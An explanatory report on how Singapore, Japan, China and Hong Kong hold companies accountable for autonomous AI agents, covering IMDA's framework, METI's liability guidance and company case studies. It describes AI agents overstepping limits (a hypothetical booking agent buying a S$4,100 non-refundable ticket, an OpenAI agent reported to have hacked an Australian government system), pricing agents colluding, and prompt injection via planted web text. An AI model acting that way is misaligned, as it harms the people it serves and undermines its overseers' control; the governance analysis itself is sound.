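# How Asian governments hold people accountable for autonomous AI agents

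## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to be accountable for one?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Businesses use agents to write code, deal with customers and run office workflows. An agent can change a database or make a payment without a person deciding on that step. When the step turns out badly, it is often unclear who must answer for it.

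Several Asian governments published texts on the problem in 2026. In January, Singapore launched guidance for companies that deploy agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Japanese ministries followed in the spring with business guidelines and a long study of who pays when AI causes harm, and Chinese authorities issued a policy on agents in May. Most of these texts are guidance and carry no fines, though guidance can still matter in court.

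### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces an answer and the user decides whether to act on it, so most kinds of harm from a bad output depend on a human choice. With an agent, that choice happens earlier or not at all. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, a group of public officials, distinguishes agentic systems from earlier generative tools. The earlier tools mainly respond when prompted, while an agentic system plans the steps itself and a person sets only the goal and the boundaries.

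An AI agent is built on a language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what developers add to the model. The model plans by outputting a series of steps toward the goal. Its tools connect it to other programs, such as a search service, a customer database or a payment system. It often has memory, a store of information from earlier sessions. It acts by calling a tool, receiving the result and picking the next step, and it repeats this loop until the task looks complete. Errors can enter at any point in the loop. The model may misread what the user wants or call the right tool with the wrong input, and an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it.

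IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it chooses among those actions. The two can vary independently. An agent that follows a rigid script but holds a company credit card can do a lot of damage with little autonomy, while one that improvises freely inside a sealed test environment can do little damage.

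No definition of "agent" has won general acceptance. France's data protection authority, CNIL, notes in *Agentic AI* (2026) that the OECD's survey of existing definitions, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), contains around ten. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) use a broad one in *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), where an agent is an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously toward a specific goal. A modest degree of autonomy is enough, so a customer-service bot that can look up an order probably qualifies. The Chinese definition, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), lists the capabilities of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.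 A loose definition would matter far more in a statute with fines than in a text without penalties.

### A rebooking that goes wrong

Suppose a customer, Mei, buys a S$450 economy ticket from Singapore to Tokyo through an online booking company. The airline cancels the flight the evening before departure. Mei types into the booking company's app that her flight was cancelled and that she needs to be in Tokyo by noon the next day. The app passes her request to an AI agent.

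The agent looks up her booking and plans to find alternatives, pick one, pay and confirm. Its search tool returns two options from the airline, a free transfer to a flight that lands at 4 p.m. and a non-refundable business-class seat, for S$4,100, on a flight that lands at 10 a.m. Her stored profile shows that she has flown business class before, on a trip her employer paid for. Only the morning flight meets the deadline, so the agent buys the seat with the card on file and emails her a confirmation. All this takes less than a minute. Mei, who could easily have moved her meeting, learns the price from her bank.

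No software crashed and no attacker interfered. Five parties had a hand in the purchase, and each has something to say for itself:

- The developer, which built the language model, sells a general-purpose system. It warned its customers against unattended purchases and never saw Mei's request.
- The provider turned the model into a travel-booking product and sold it to the booking company. Its product came with a spending limit, which the booking company switched off. Besides, it was the developer's model that misjudged a plain request.
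- The deployer is the booking company, which put the agent to work. It switched off the limit to clear a queue of stranded passengers, and it relied on the provider's assurance that the agent chose sensible fares. Mei had ticked a box that let the app buy replacements for her.
- Mei is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acted. She asked for a flight and gave a deadline. Nobody showed her a price.
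- The airline received a complete order with a valid card and displayed the fare conditions. It had no reason to ask whether a person or a program was buying.

All of these statements can be true at once. IMDA describes the general problem as several actors "diffusing accountability". Its diagram of the supply chain includes more parties than Mei's story, with separate entries for companies that run agent platforms and companies that supply tools. Roles also overlap in practice. A booking company that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer, and could no longer blame a supplier for the missing limit.

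IMDA distinguishes erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope. Which kind of action the agent took depends on what Mei had allowed. If the box she ticked covered any replacement flight, the agent made a bad choice within its permitted scope. If it covered only a like-for-like swap, buying that seat was unauthorised.

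At least in Japan, the agent itself cannot owe Mei anything, because it is not a legal person. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation that works on digital business, adds that the Civil Code's rules on human agents do not directly apply to AI agents either, so a developer, a provider or a user must be liable for what the agent does.

The example is invented, but officials have analysed a similar one. In METI's *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a guide to civil liability for the use of AI, a customer asks a company's support agent whether an online course qualifies for a public subsidy. The agent searches outside sources and wrongly answers yes, so the customer enrols but doesn't receive the subsidy.

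### What people mean by accountability

Officials and companies use the word "accountability" for at least four different things, and a party can satisfy one of them while failing another.

Part of accountability consists of duties that apply before any harm occurs. Somebody has to decide whether an agent should handle payments, limit what it can reach, test it and tell users what it may do. In Mei's case, the obvious measure is a price cap. A cap built into the payment system holds whatever the model outputs, while an instruction to the model to be frugal may fail. IMDA recommends the first kind of control for riskier actions.

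Human oversight, or supervision during use, covers the arrangements that let a person understand, approve, correct or stop what an agent does. A company can have a person approve every action, approve only the critical ones, or approve none and audit them later. The usual method is a checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before it acts. IMDA suggests checkpoints for irreversible actions such as payments, for unusual behaviour, and for purchases above a limit the user has set. Under any of these, the agent would have needed approval before buying a non-refundable ticket at nine times the original fare.

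A known weakness of checkpoints is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, especially after it has worked well. If an employee of the booking company had to approve each rebooking that night, then after two hundred sensible ones they might approve Mei's without reading the price. MIC and METI advise approvers to think through the grounds for a decision independently before they accept it. The advice is sound, but following it takes time, which the company bought the agent to save. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

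Explaining what happened is a separate matter. Mei wants to know why she owes S$4,100, and the booking company needs to know whether the next customer will have the same trouble. Answering either question requires records of what the agent searched, what results it got and which permission it used. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute because, as IMDA warns, it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Companies also tend to hold the records. METI expects this to hurt claimants in court, because claimants carry the burden of proof and the companies may invoke trade secrets.

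The last part of accountability is payment for damage. The booking company might refund Mei within the hour to keep her as a customer, without anyone ever finding out why the agent picked that fare. But a company that set limits, trained its staff and kept good logs may persuade a court that it took due care, leaving Mei with the loss even though everyone agrees the purchase was a mistake.

### Fault, defects and the weight of guidance

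That last outcome follows from fault liability, under which someone must pay for harm only if they failed to take due care. According to METI, Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code requires the injured person to show that the other party could foresee the harm and breached a duty to avoid it, that a legally protected interest was infringed, and that the breach caused damage. How much care a court expects depends on the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake and the position of the person who acted.

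The first requirement of this test is hard to apply to agents. Courts have traditionally looked for carelessness in a human decision, and no employee decided to buy Mei's ticket. They have to look instead at the earlier decisions of the people who built the agent, gave it the card and removed the limit. METI handles this by separating assistive AI, which supports a person's final judgment, from substitutive AI, which reasonably replaces it.

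Japanese law partly addresses the problem of companies blaming one another. Under Article 719, if the careless acts of several parties combine to cause one loss, each is liable for all of it, even if they did not conspire. Mei could then collect from whichever company was easiest to sue, but she would first have to prove fault against each company she wanted to hold liable.

Mei would probably start with a claim under her contract with the booking company anyway. METI says little about such claims because they depend on the terms of each contract, which may limit what the company owes. It concentrates on the rules that apply where no contract settles the matter. Those rules would govern a claim by Mei against the developer, with which she has no contract.

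Product liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product, and the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under Japanese law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety it should normally have. Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable goods, so it does not cover software on its own, such as a booking agent on a server. Software inside a robot, however, can make the robot defective.

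Fault liability also gives some force to soft law, which is official guidance that carries no penalty of its own but can shape what courts and regulators expect. MIC and METI chose soft law for their guidelines because they reasoned that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. According to METI, following or ignoring the guidelines does not decide whether a company was at fault. But a company that assessed its risks as the guidelines suggest can better argue that it could not have foreseen a freak event, and a company that took reasonable precautions is less likely to be found in breach. The booking company's compliance file would therefore be evidence in Mei's case, even though no official could have fined the company for not having one.

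Binding law creates duties that the state or a court can enforce, but statutes vary in how strict they are. Japan's AI Promotion Act is an act of parliament with 28 articles. Only one of them in substance addresses companies, and none sets a penalty, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). South Korea's AI law goes further and defines a category of high-impact AI for listed fields in which errors can seriously affect life, safety or rights.

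### The main instruments in Singapore, Japan, China and Hong Kong

Names vary between translations. Xinhua calls the Chinese policy "implementation guidelines", while Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates it as "implementation opinions". METI's English title for its liability guide is *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026). Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data issued a leaflet on agentic AI, PCPD (2026), whose safety checklist draws on a mainland Chinese practice guide from the month before.

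| Instrument | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Names agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 | IMDA | Guidance | Yes |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Promulgated 4 June 2025; fully in force 1 September 2025 | National Diet | Binding law, no penalties | No |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | MIC and METI | Non-binding soft law | Yes |
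| Japan: guidance on civil liability for AI | 9 April 2026 | METI | Non-binding reading of existing law | Yes |
| China: implementation guidelines on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Cyberspace Administration, NDRC (economic planning) and MIIT (industry) | Government policy guidelines | Yes |
| China: security guide for deploying and using agents | July 2026 | Secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee | Practice guide | Yes |
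| Hong Kong: leaflet on agentic AI | August 2026 | PCPD | General reference only | Yes |

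## How does Singapore make organisations answer for their agents?

Singapore places most of the responsibility on the deployer. IMDA wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under it, these organisations and the people who oversee their agents remain accountable for what the agents do. The framework lists no separate duties for model developers. Deployers are supposed to obtain what they need from developers by contract, which a bank can do more easily than a shop that accepts a supplier's standard terms.

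Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI, it builds on a general AI framework from 2020. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The revision added over a dozen case studies, mostly about companies' own systems. The case studies are useful as designs but contain little about how often the agents made mistakes.

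### Deciding what an agent may do

The first of the framework's four parts, on assessing and bounding risks, covers decisions an organisation makes before it deploys an agent. IMDA wants it to ask whether a task suits an agent, because software that follows fixed rules is sometimes the better choice. If an agent seems suitable, the organisation estimates how much damage an error would do and how likely one is. The damage tends to be greater if the agent can see sensitive data, change records, or take steps that are hard to reverse, such as completing a sale. Errors become more likely as the agent gets more freedom and more complex tasks. Exposure to outside data also makes them more likely, because an attacker can plant instructions on a web page that the agent reads. In version 1.5, IMDA added two more factors, the complexity of the whole system and the use of an outside supplier's agent,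 which the deployer may be unable to inspect.

The organisation then sets limits on its agents. An agent should have only the tools and data that its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. For routine processes, IMDA suggests making the agent follow a standard procedure instead of devising its own plan. The organisation also needs a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Every agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. IMDA sets no threshold for the risk that remains and leaves the organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

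Dayos, a business-software company headquartered in Singapore, went through this exercise when it replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a fix, the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample of cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and drafts a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

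The score for realistic review matters because a checkpoint is useless if nobody has time to use it. Where review is impractical, a company must either keep the agent off the task or automate it fully, which is acceptable if mistakes are easy to undo. The booking company in Mei's case let its agent make non-refundable purchases on its own. Under Dayos's criteria, such purchases would be unlikely to belong in the lowest tier.

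OCBC, a Singapore bank, gave its agents much less freedom. At its private-banking subsidiary, agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff check the memo and make every decision about the client.

### Who answers, and where the agent must stop

The next part of IMDA's framework, on making humans "meaningfully accountable", begins by dividing responsibilities within the organisation. Senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly try to break them. Employees who use agents attend training, follow the policies and report faults.

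PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, divided the work similarly for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and adequate human oversight. The technology-risk team advises on controls, an internal AI team builds and monitors the system, and the specialists who use a draft must check it before anyone relies on it.

IMDA advises the deployer to agree in its contracts with suppliers who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The deployer should also ask for disclosures about what the agent can do, logs of its tool calls and separate credentials for each agent. If a supplier cannot offer these, the deployer should consider another product or narrow the agent's task, such as by denying it access to sensitive data. These measures help the deployer more than they help a customer. A contract between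 the booking company and its provider may decide which of them bears a loss, but Mei is not a party to it and would probably never see it.

High-stakes actions need checkpoints too, as do the irreversible and unusual ones relevant to Mei's ticket. IMDA's examples of high-stakes actions are editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and anything that may trigger liability. It also advises that the agent's request for approval be short and make the risk clear, since few people can judge a long log. The approver may do better to edit a complex plan than to accept or reject it whole, and the organisation can require written reasons for high-risk actions. If no approver is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

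In version 1.5, IMDA suggests that organisations look for automation bias by measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving proposals without properly checking them, or that the agent's proposals are good. An organisation would have to re-examine a sample of approvals to tell which.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, supplied the most detailed example of checkpoints. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy software. The default rules depend on what the agent is about to do:

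| Action | Default rule | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval | Not applicable |
| Edit a file | Approval | The current session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch data from the internet | Approval | Not stated |
| Use an external tool | Rules to allow, ask or deny, and a trust check when a new tool server first connects | Depends on the rule |

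Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. Looser settings for file edits may be acceptable for a prototype with no access to live systems, while a project that holds passwords or sensitive data needs stricter ones. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains it in plain language, for example by saying that the command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. Users approve the commands themselves, so the person responsible for stopping a job is often the engineer who wants it finished.

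Permanent approval spares that engineer from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, but it can also let an unsafe version of that command run unchecked. For example, a developer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later issue the same command with an extra instruction that writes an unexpected file. Tencent addresses this with a monitor that looks for suspicious commands and can require fresh approval even for a type of command the user has approved before. Safety then depends on how many suspicious commands the monitor catches, which the case study doesn't report.

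### Technical controls, gradual release and later changes

The framework's third part covers technical controls. Throughout, IMDA prefers hard limits to instructions given to the model, except for risks that are difficult to define in fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, takes so many forms that another model may be better at detecting it.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, sets hard limits on the AI agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director gives the agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against those terms and blocks any that break them. The hardware also prevents the agent from accessing names, salaries and bank details, so an attacker who tricks the agent cannot extract them. The director makes the main decision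 before the run, and nobody has to approve each payment. A similar ceiling would have stopped the purchase of Mei's ticket, but an error below the ceiling could still get through.

After testing an agent's whole workflow, the deployer should release it gradually. It can start with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, did all three with coding agents. It gave its staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Staff could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. GovTech also blocked connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools, so the agents had only their built-in abilities.

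GovTech used this period to set up central logging and a route to a short list of approved tools, and to test its own safeguards by attacking them. The second phase was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5. This phase makes the agents available to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. The first approved tool is the design program Figma.

GovTech also changed its safeguards after developers found the original set-up for reaching approved tools too complex and constant requests for approval tired the people who had to answer them. It let users run agents inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where an agent can execute some commands without asking. Replacing some human checks with this technical barrier is sensible if the sandbox is secure, and it suggests that agents can need fewer checkpoints as other controls improve.

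Once an agent is running, IMDA expects the deployer to monitor it and keep failure logs that nobody can delete. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require pausing the agent until a person has reviewed the problem. Version 1.5 also allows a light review for small edits to an agent's instructions after release, but a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. The booking company switched off a spending limit to clear a queue, which would surely count as more than a small edit.

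### What users need to know

The fourth part concerns end users, and IMDA gives different advice for customers and for employees. Organisations should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent at the point of interaction, not in a separate document. They should also tell customers what the agent is allowed to do, how the organisation uses their data and whom to contact when something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training as well. IMDA wants them to recognise common failures, such as an agent that gets stuck in a loop after an error, and to keep practising their own skills. Agents may take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff learn, which could eventually leave nobody able to do critical work when an agent breaks down.

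Workday, a business-software company, gives users of its recruiting agent a factsheet. The factsheet lists what the agent does, such as comparing candidates with a job's requirements, and what it cannot do, such as deciding whom to hire.

This part of the framework also shifts some work onto users. IMDA suggests that organisations define users' responsibilities, for example by asking them to double-check all information from the agent. An engineer can check a piece of code, but a customer usually cannot check an agent's information because she sees neither its sources nor the alternatives it rejected. After a loss, a company might point out that it told users to check, but the framework does not make this a defence, and IMDA's general position that deployers remain accountable weighs against treating it as one.

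### When several agents interact

Version 1.5 adds a discussion of systems in which several agents work together. The simplest problem is sprawl, where staff create agents faster than anyone keeps track of them. IMDA's remedy is a central system that issues every agent's identity and permissions. Agents can also interpret a shared task differently or pursue incompatible goals. In IMDA's example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

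In a harder case, pricing agents from different companies might observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this behaviour in older pricing algorithms and are now looking for it in agents built on language models.

Testing each agent alone may miss such behaviour, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several unpredictable agents work together. IMDA recommends testing the agents as a group, limiting the memory they share and making them exchange structured messages instead of free text, so that fewer unintended instructions pass between them. These measures suit agents that one organisation controls, but when agents from separate companies interact, each company may be unable to inspect the other's system.

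Accountability is also least clear in that situation. Each deployer answers for its own agent, but in the pricing example every agent may have stayed within its permissions, and customers overpay because of the agents' combined actions. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. It proposes no rule for dividing responsibility among deployers whose agents cause harm together.

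### What gives voluntary guidance force

Since the framework carries no fines, pressure to follow it comes from general law, from sector regulators and from the way lawyers use it.

Singapore's existing laws apply whether or not a company uses an agent. For example, MDDI (2026) said on 7 July that employers using AI tools must still meet the fair-employment requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. In a reply the previous October, MDDI (2025) also listed the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act among the laws that apply. Each of these laws addresses a particular kind of harm, and none covers an unwanted S$4,100 ticket. Mei would have to rely on her contract or on general consumer and negligence law.

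The framework may serve there as a benchmark of due care. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, advises organisations to review their agents against it and assess the gaps.

Financial institutions face firmer expectations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk on 13 November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that the guidelines cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and that firms may tailor their approach to their risks. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the provisions on oversight and risk-management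 systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls and staff capability take effect on 7 October 2028.

Financial institutions will also be accountable to MAS for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank in the booking company's position could still make a claim against its provider under their contract, but it would have to answer to MAS for the agent. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than a statute, but MAS licenses and inspects the firms they cover, so a bank has a much stronger reason to comply than a travel company has to follow IMDA's guidance.

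Before MAS finished the guidelines, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, confirmed that they would cover agents, Fintech News Singapore reported. MAS has yet to set out detailed expectations for agents, and plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on them would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Until then, institutions can use a toolkit from a consortium of banks and other companies. MAS released the toolkit, which also covers agents, on 20 March 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*).

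MAS wants consumers to take care even before the rules are in place. In November its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned them not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts because safeguards were still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) covers deliberate attacks. It published general guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024 and added a supplement on agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). CSA consulted on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025 (Rajah & Tann Asia, *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*) and released the final text on 17 June 2026. The supplement's measures are voluntary (Baker McKenzie, 2026). IMDA refers deployers to the draft for a technique called taint tracing, in which a security team maps a system's workflows to see where untrusted data could travel. Nobody attacked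 the agent in Mei's case, but if a fraudulent travel site had hidden instructions in its search results, such a map could have shown in advance that text from the site could reach the payment tool.

CSA has also warned about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that works through chat apps and whose makers released it with few security controls. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, CSA issued an advisory listing dangers such as weak access controls and malicious add-ons. CSA pointed users to IMDA's case study on deploying the product responsibly. IMDA advises against running OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and recommends several agents with narrow roles over a single agent with unrestricted access.

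### Should any of it be mandatory?

Members of parliament have repeatedly asked MDDI whether it will turn guidance into binding rules. Before the framework existed, Andre Low asked about the government's specific plan to regulate agents. MDDI replied on 14 October 2025 that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges" and that existing rules and guidelines already applied. It said it was reviewing how to adapt them to more autonomous systems.

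After the launch, Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability if companies did not have to disclose their agents to the public, and what would trigger a move to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. On 6 May, MDDI (2026) answered that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review, and that the framework encourages disclosure. It did not say what would trigger a move to enforceable standards.

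The sentence about human review is hard to take literally. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, so under a strict reading, a person would have to check every email from a customer-service agent.

Alex Yeo then asked which risk factors would justify regulation and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs. In its July reply, MDDI said the need for regulation depends on how a company deploys the technology, what harm may follow and whether existing measures work. It did not say whether it would require oversight. When Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to deployers, MDDI (2026) responded on 5 August with the framework's recommendations on governance and risk controls. On mandatory rules, it referred him to the July reply. MDDI did not say whether a company that disregards those recommendations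 breaches a duty to anyone.

The ministry has an argument for waiting. In July it said that sector guidelines may not require compliance at first but give regulators feedback for later policies. It also pointed to a case where it had acted, a law against manipulated digital content of election candidates. GovTech's experience partly supports this view. If a 2025 statute had required a person to approve every command, GovTech could not have adopted its sandboxes a few months later.

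But the feedback comes mainly from companies that choose to take part, and a firm with poor controls has little reason to volunteer a case study. A person who suffers a loss also gains little from a framework that the company was free to ignore. Disclosure seems the easiest requirement to make binding first, since telling customers that they are dealing with an agent would not lock companies into any technical design. In its answer to Lim, MDDI gave no reason for leaving disclosure voluntary.

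The ministry's tone changed in the autumn. On 17 September, Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" protect passengers, and said AI would need similar arrangements in time, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Many aviation rules are binding, so the comparison implies that AI will eventually need more than guidance. But the measures she listed for now were testing, technical research and practical advice.

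In October at least three MPs submitted questions about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government system in June. Teo replied in writing on 6 October that no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack involving an unsupervised agent, and that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in her ministry, told parliament about a review of regulatory frameworks in light of agents' greater autonomy. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) quotes him, and his description of the review matches MDDI's reply of a year earlier almost word for word. The study of high-risk uses is the newer commitment, and neither Teo nor Tan gave a date or a draft rule for it.

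Another MP, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until weeks later. Tan did not cite any such duty. He said that Singapore welcomes companies that take responsibility, but that it cannot wait for others to report an attack, so organisations must protect themselves. The government will keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules.

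Tan also described a more ordinary failure at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, where an employee used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. A script is not an agent, but the case shows that an employee can cause a large data leak with a tool that management may not know about.

In a parliamentary debate on 4 November, Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, summarised the government's position: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that GovTech is building an internal registry that links public agencies' agents to the officers responsible for them. For the private sector, Lau said that MAS and IMDA are each working with companies on ways to verify agents, and that firms such as Visa and Google have their own efforts. The government will build on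 this work and assess whether Singapore may eventually need a national registry.

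## How does Japan decide who pays when an agent causes harm?

Japan's economy ministry has tried to explain what standard of care the law requires of a company that deploys an agent, which Singapore's government has not done for its own law. In April 2026 the ministry published a 100-page guide to how courts might apply existing civil law when AI causes harm, with a short discussion of agents near the end. Courts are free to ignore the guide, but they have very few earlier rulings on AI to rely on instead.

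### A law without penalties

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 does little to help an injured person. It mostly organises the government's work through an AI Strategy Headquarters and an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese technology vendor. On 19 December, the headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 of the Act, which encourages developers and users of AI to make voluntary efforts.

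Japan is deliberately restrained in regulating AI. METI says the country combines existing law with soft law, and considers new regulation only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to handle voluntarily. Someone who suffers a loss because of an agent therefore depends on ordinary civil liability rules.

The main soft law is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries, MIC and METI, first issued in April 2024 and revise every year. They give separate advice to developers, providers and deployers, whereas Singapore's framework addresses deployers. In version 1.2, the ministries tell deployers to follow the provider's instructions, stay within the uses the provider intended, and check that the system works as specified. Each company should also name a person responsible for accountability, which the ministries define as taking "actual and legal responsibilities for AI".

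Most of the new advice on agents is in an appendix. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) describes one of the appendix's examples, an airline's agent that suggests destinations and books flights, much like the agent that bought Mei's ticket. The appendix warns that an agent can do more than give false information. It may also order goods or delete files against a person's wishes. The appendix advises companies to rank decisions by importance and choose which ones need human judgment. Kitahama interprets this to mean that companies may use an agent's autonomy freely where little is at stake, but should build human decisions into the process where the risk is serious. Another law firm, Oh-Ebashi (2026), notes that the appendix also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need.

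None of this tells Mei whether she can recover S$4,100. For that, a court would have to decide whether somebody was careless.

### Assistive AI

Companies had complained that they could not predict who a court would hold liable when AI caused harm, and so hesitated to adopt it. METI convened a study group of legal and technical experts under Otsuka Tadashi, a law professor at Waseda University, and invited public comments on its draft for about a month. The resulting guidance works through seven hypothetical cases. It sorts AI into two categories by how a company uses it, so the same model can belong to either.

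Assistive AI supports a person who makes the final decision. METI thinks most current AI is assistive. A company owes the same care whether or not it uses assistive AI, so it cannot blame the AI for a bad decision and does not face a stricter standard for using it.

In the first case, a delivery company's route-planning AI sends a driver down a road too narrow for his vehicle. He hesitates, but his schedule is tight and late deliveries carry penalties, so he drives on and damages a customer's goods.

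This pressure probably does not excuse the driver, because he can see that a road is narrow and turn back. If he is at fault, his employer must also pay under Article 715 of the Civil Code. Managers who ordered drivers to always obey the AI might also be at fault.

In the second case, a lawyer relies on an AI's summary of past judgments without looking them up. Several of the judgments do not exist, and the client loses. METI thinks the lawyer would probably be liable, because any competent lawyer would have checked.

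One participant in the study group challenged this approach. Research suggests that people pay less attention when they work alongside advanced AI, so it may be unfair to call a professional negligent merely for missing an AI's error. The alternative would be to ask whether the professional used the AI sensibly in the first place. METI records this opinion without adopting it. The objection is serious because the assistive category assumes that a person can catch mistakes, and automation bias makes that less likely as the AI improves.

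Developers and providers of assistive AI seldom have to pay third parties, because another person decides how to act on the output before any harm occurs. METI cites a 2018 Fukushima District Court case in which trees scratched a car on a narrow road. The driver had followed the navigation system, but the court held that he should have relied on his own judgment and found the manufacturers not liable. A developer or provider may still be liable if it failed to explain important limits of its product or left out safeguards against a risk that users could not easily foresee or control.

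### Substitutive AI

Substitutive AI replaces all or part of a person's judgment, and the company relies on its output. A supplier cannot put a product in this category just by advertising it as autonomous. METI also requires the AI to pass two tests.

Leaving a decision to AI meets the test of necessity if it brings benefits that would be hard to get with a person involved. For example, there may be too much work for people to do, or the work may have to happen at a time or place that people cannot easily cover. If a person could reasonably check the output, the company may have a duty to have someone do so.

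The test of accuracy and safety is whether the AI does the job at least as well as a reasonable person would, or keeps the risk of harm under adequate control by comparison. Compliance with regulations or industry standards helps to show this, as does widespread use. A company can also test the AI in its own working conditions, taking into account the supplier's benchmark results and the AI's known errors.

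The comparison covers the whole work process, so an AI that is weak at part of a job may still meet the standard if people or other software handle that part. The standard can also rise once reliable AI is common in a field, because a court may then compare a company's system with other AI systems instead of with a person.

Some uses need human judgment however accurate the AI is. The law may require a person to make the decision, as METI assumes for legal services, or a person may need to assess the risk that the output infringes other people's rights, as with generated images for advertisements.

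### The cash-machine judgments

No Japanese court has directly decided how to judge negligence when a company lets AI act without a human making the final decision. METI takes its answer from two Supreme Court judgments about cash machines, which have long paid out money without a clerk's approval.

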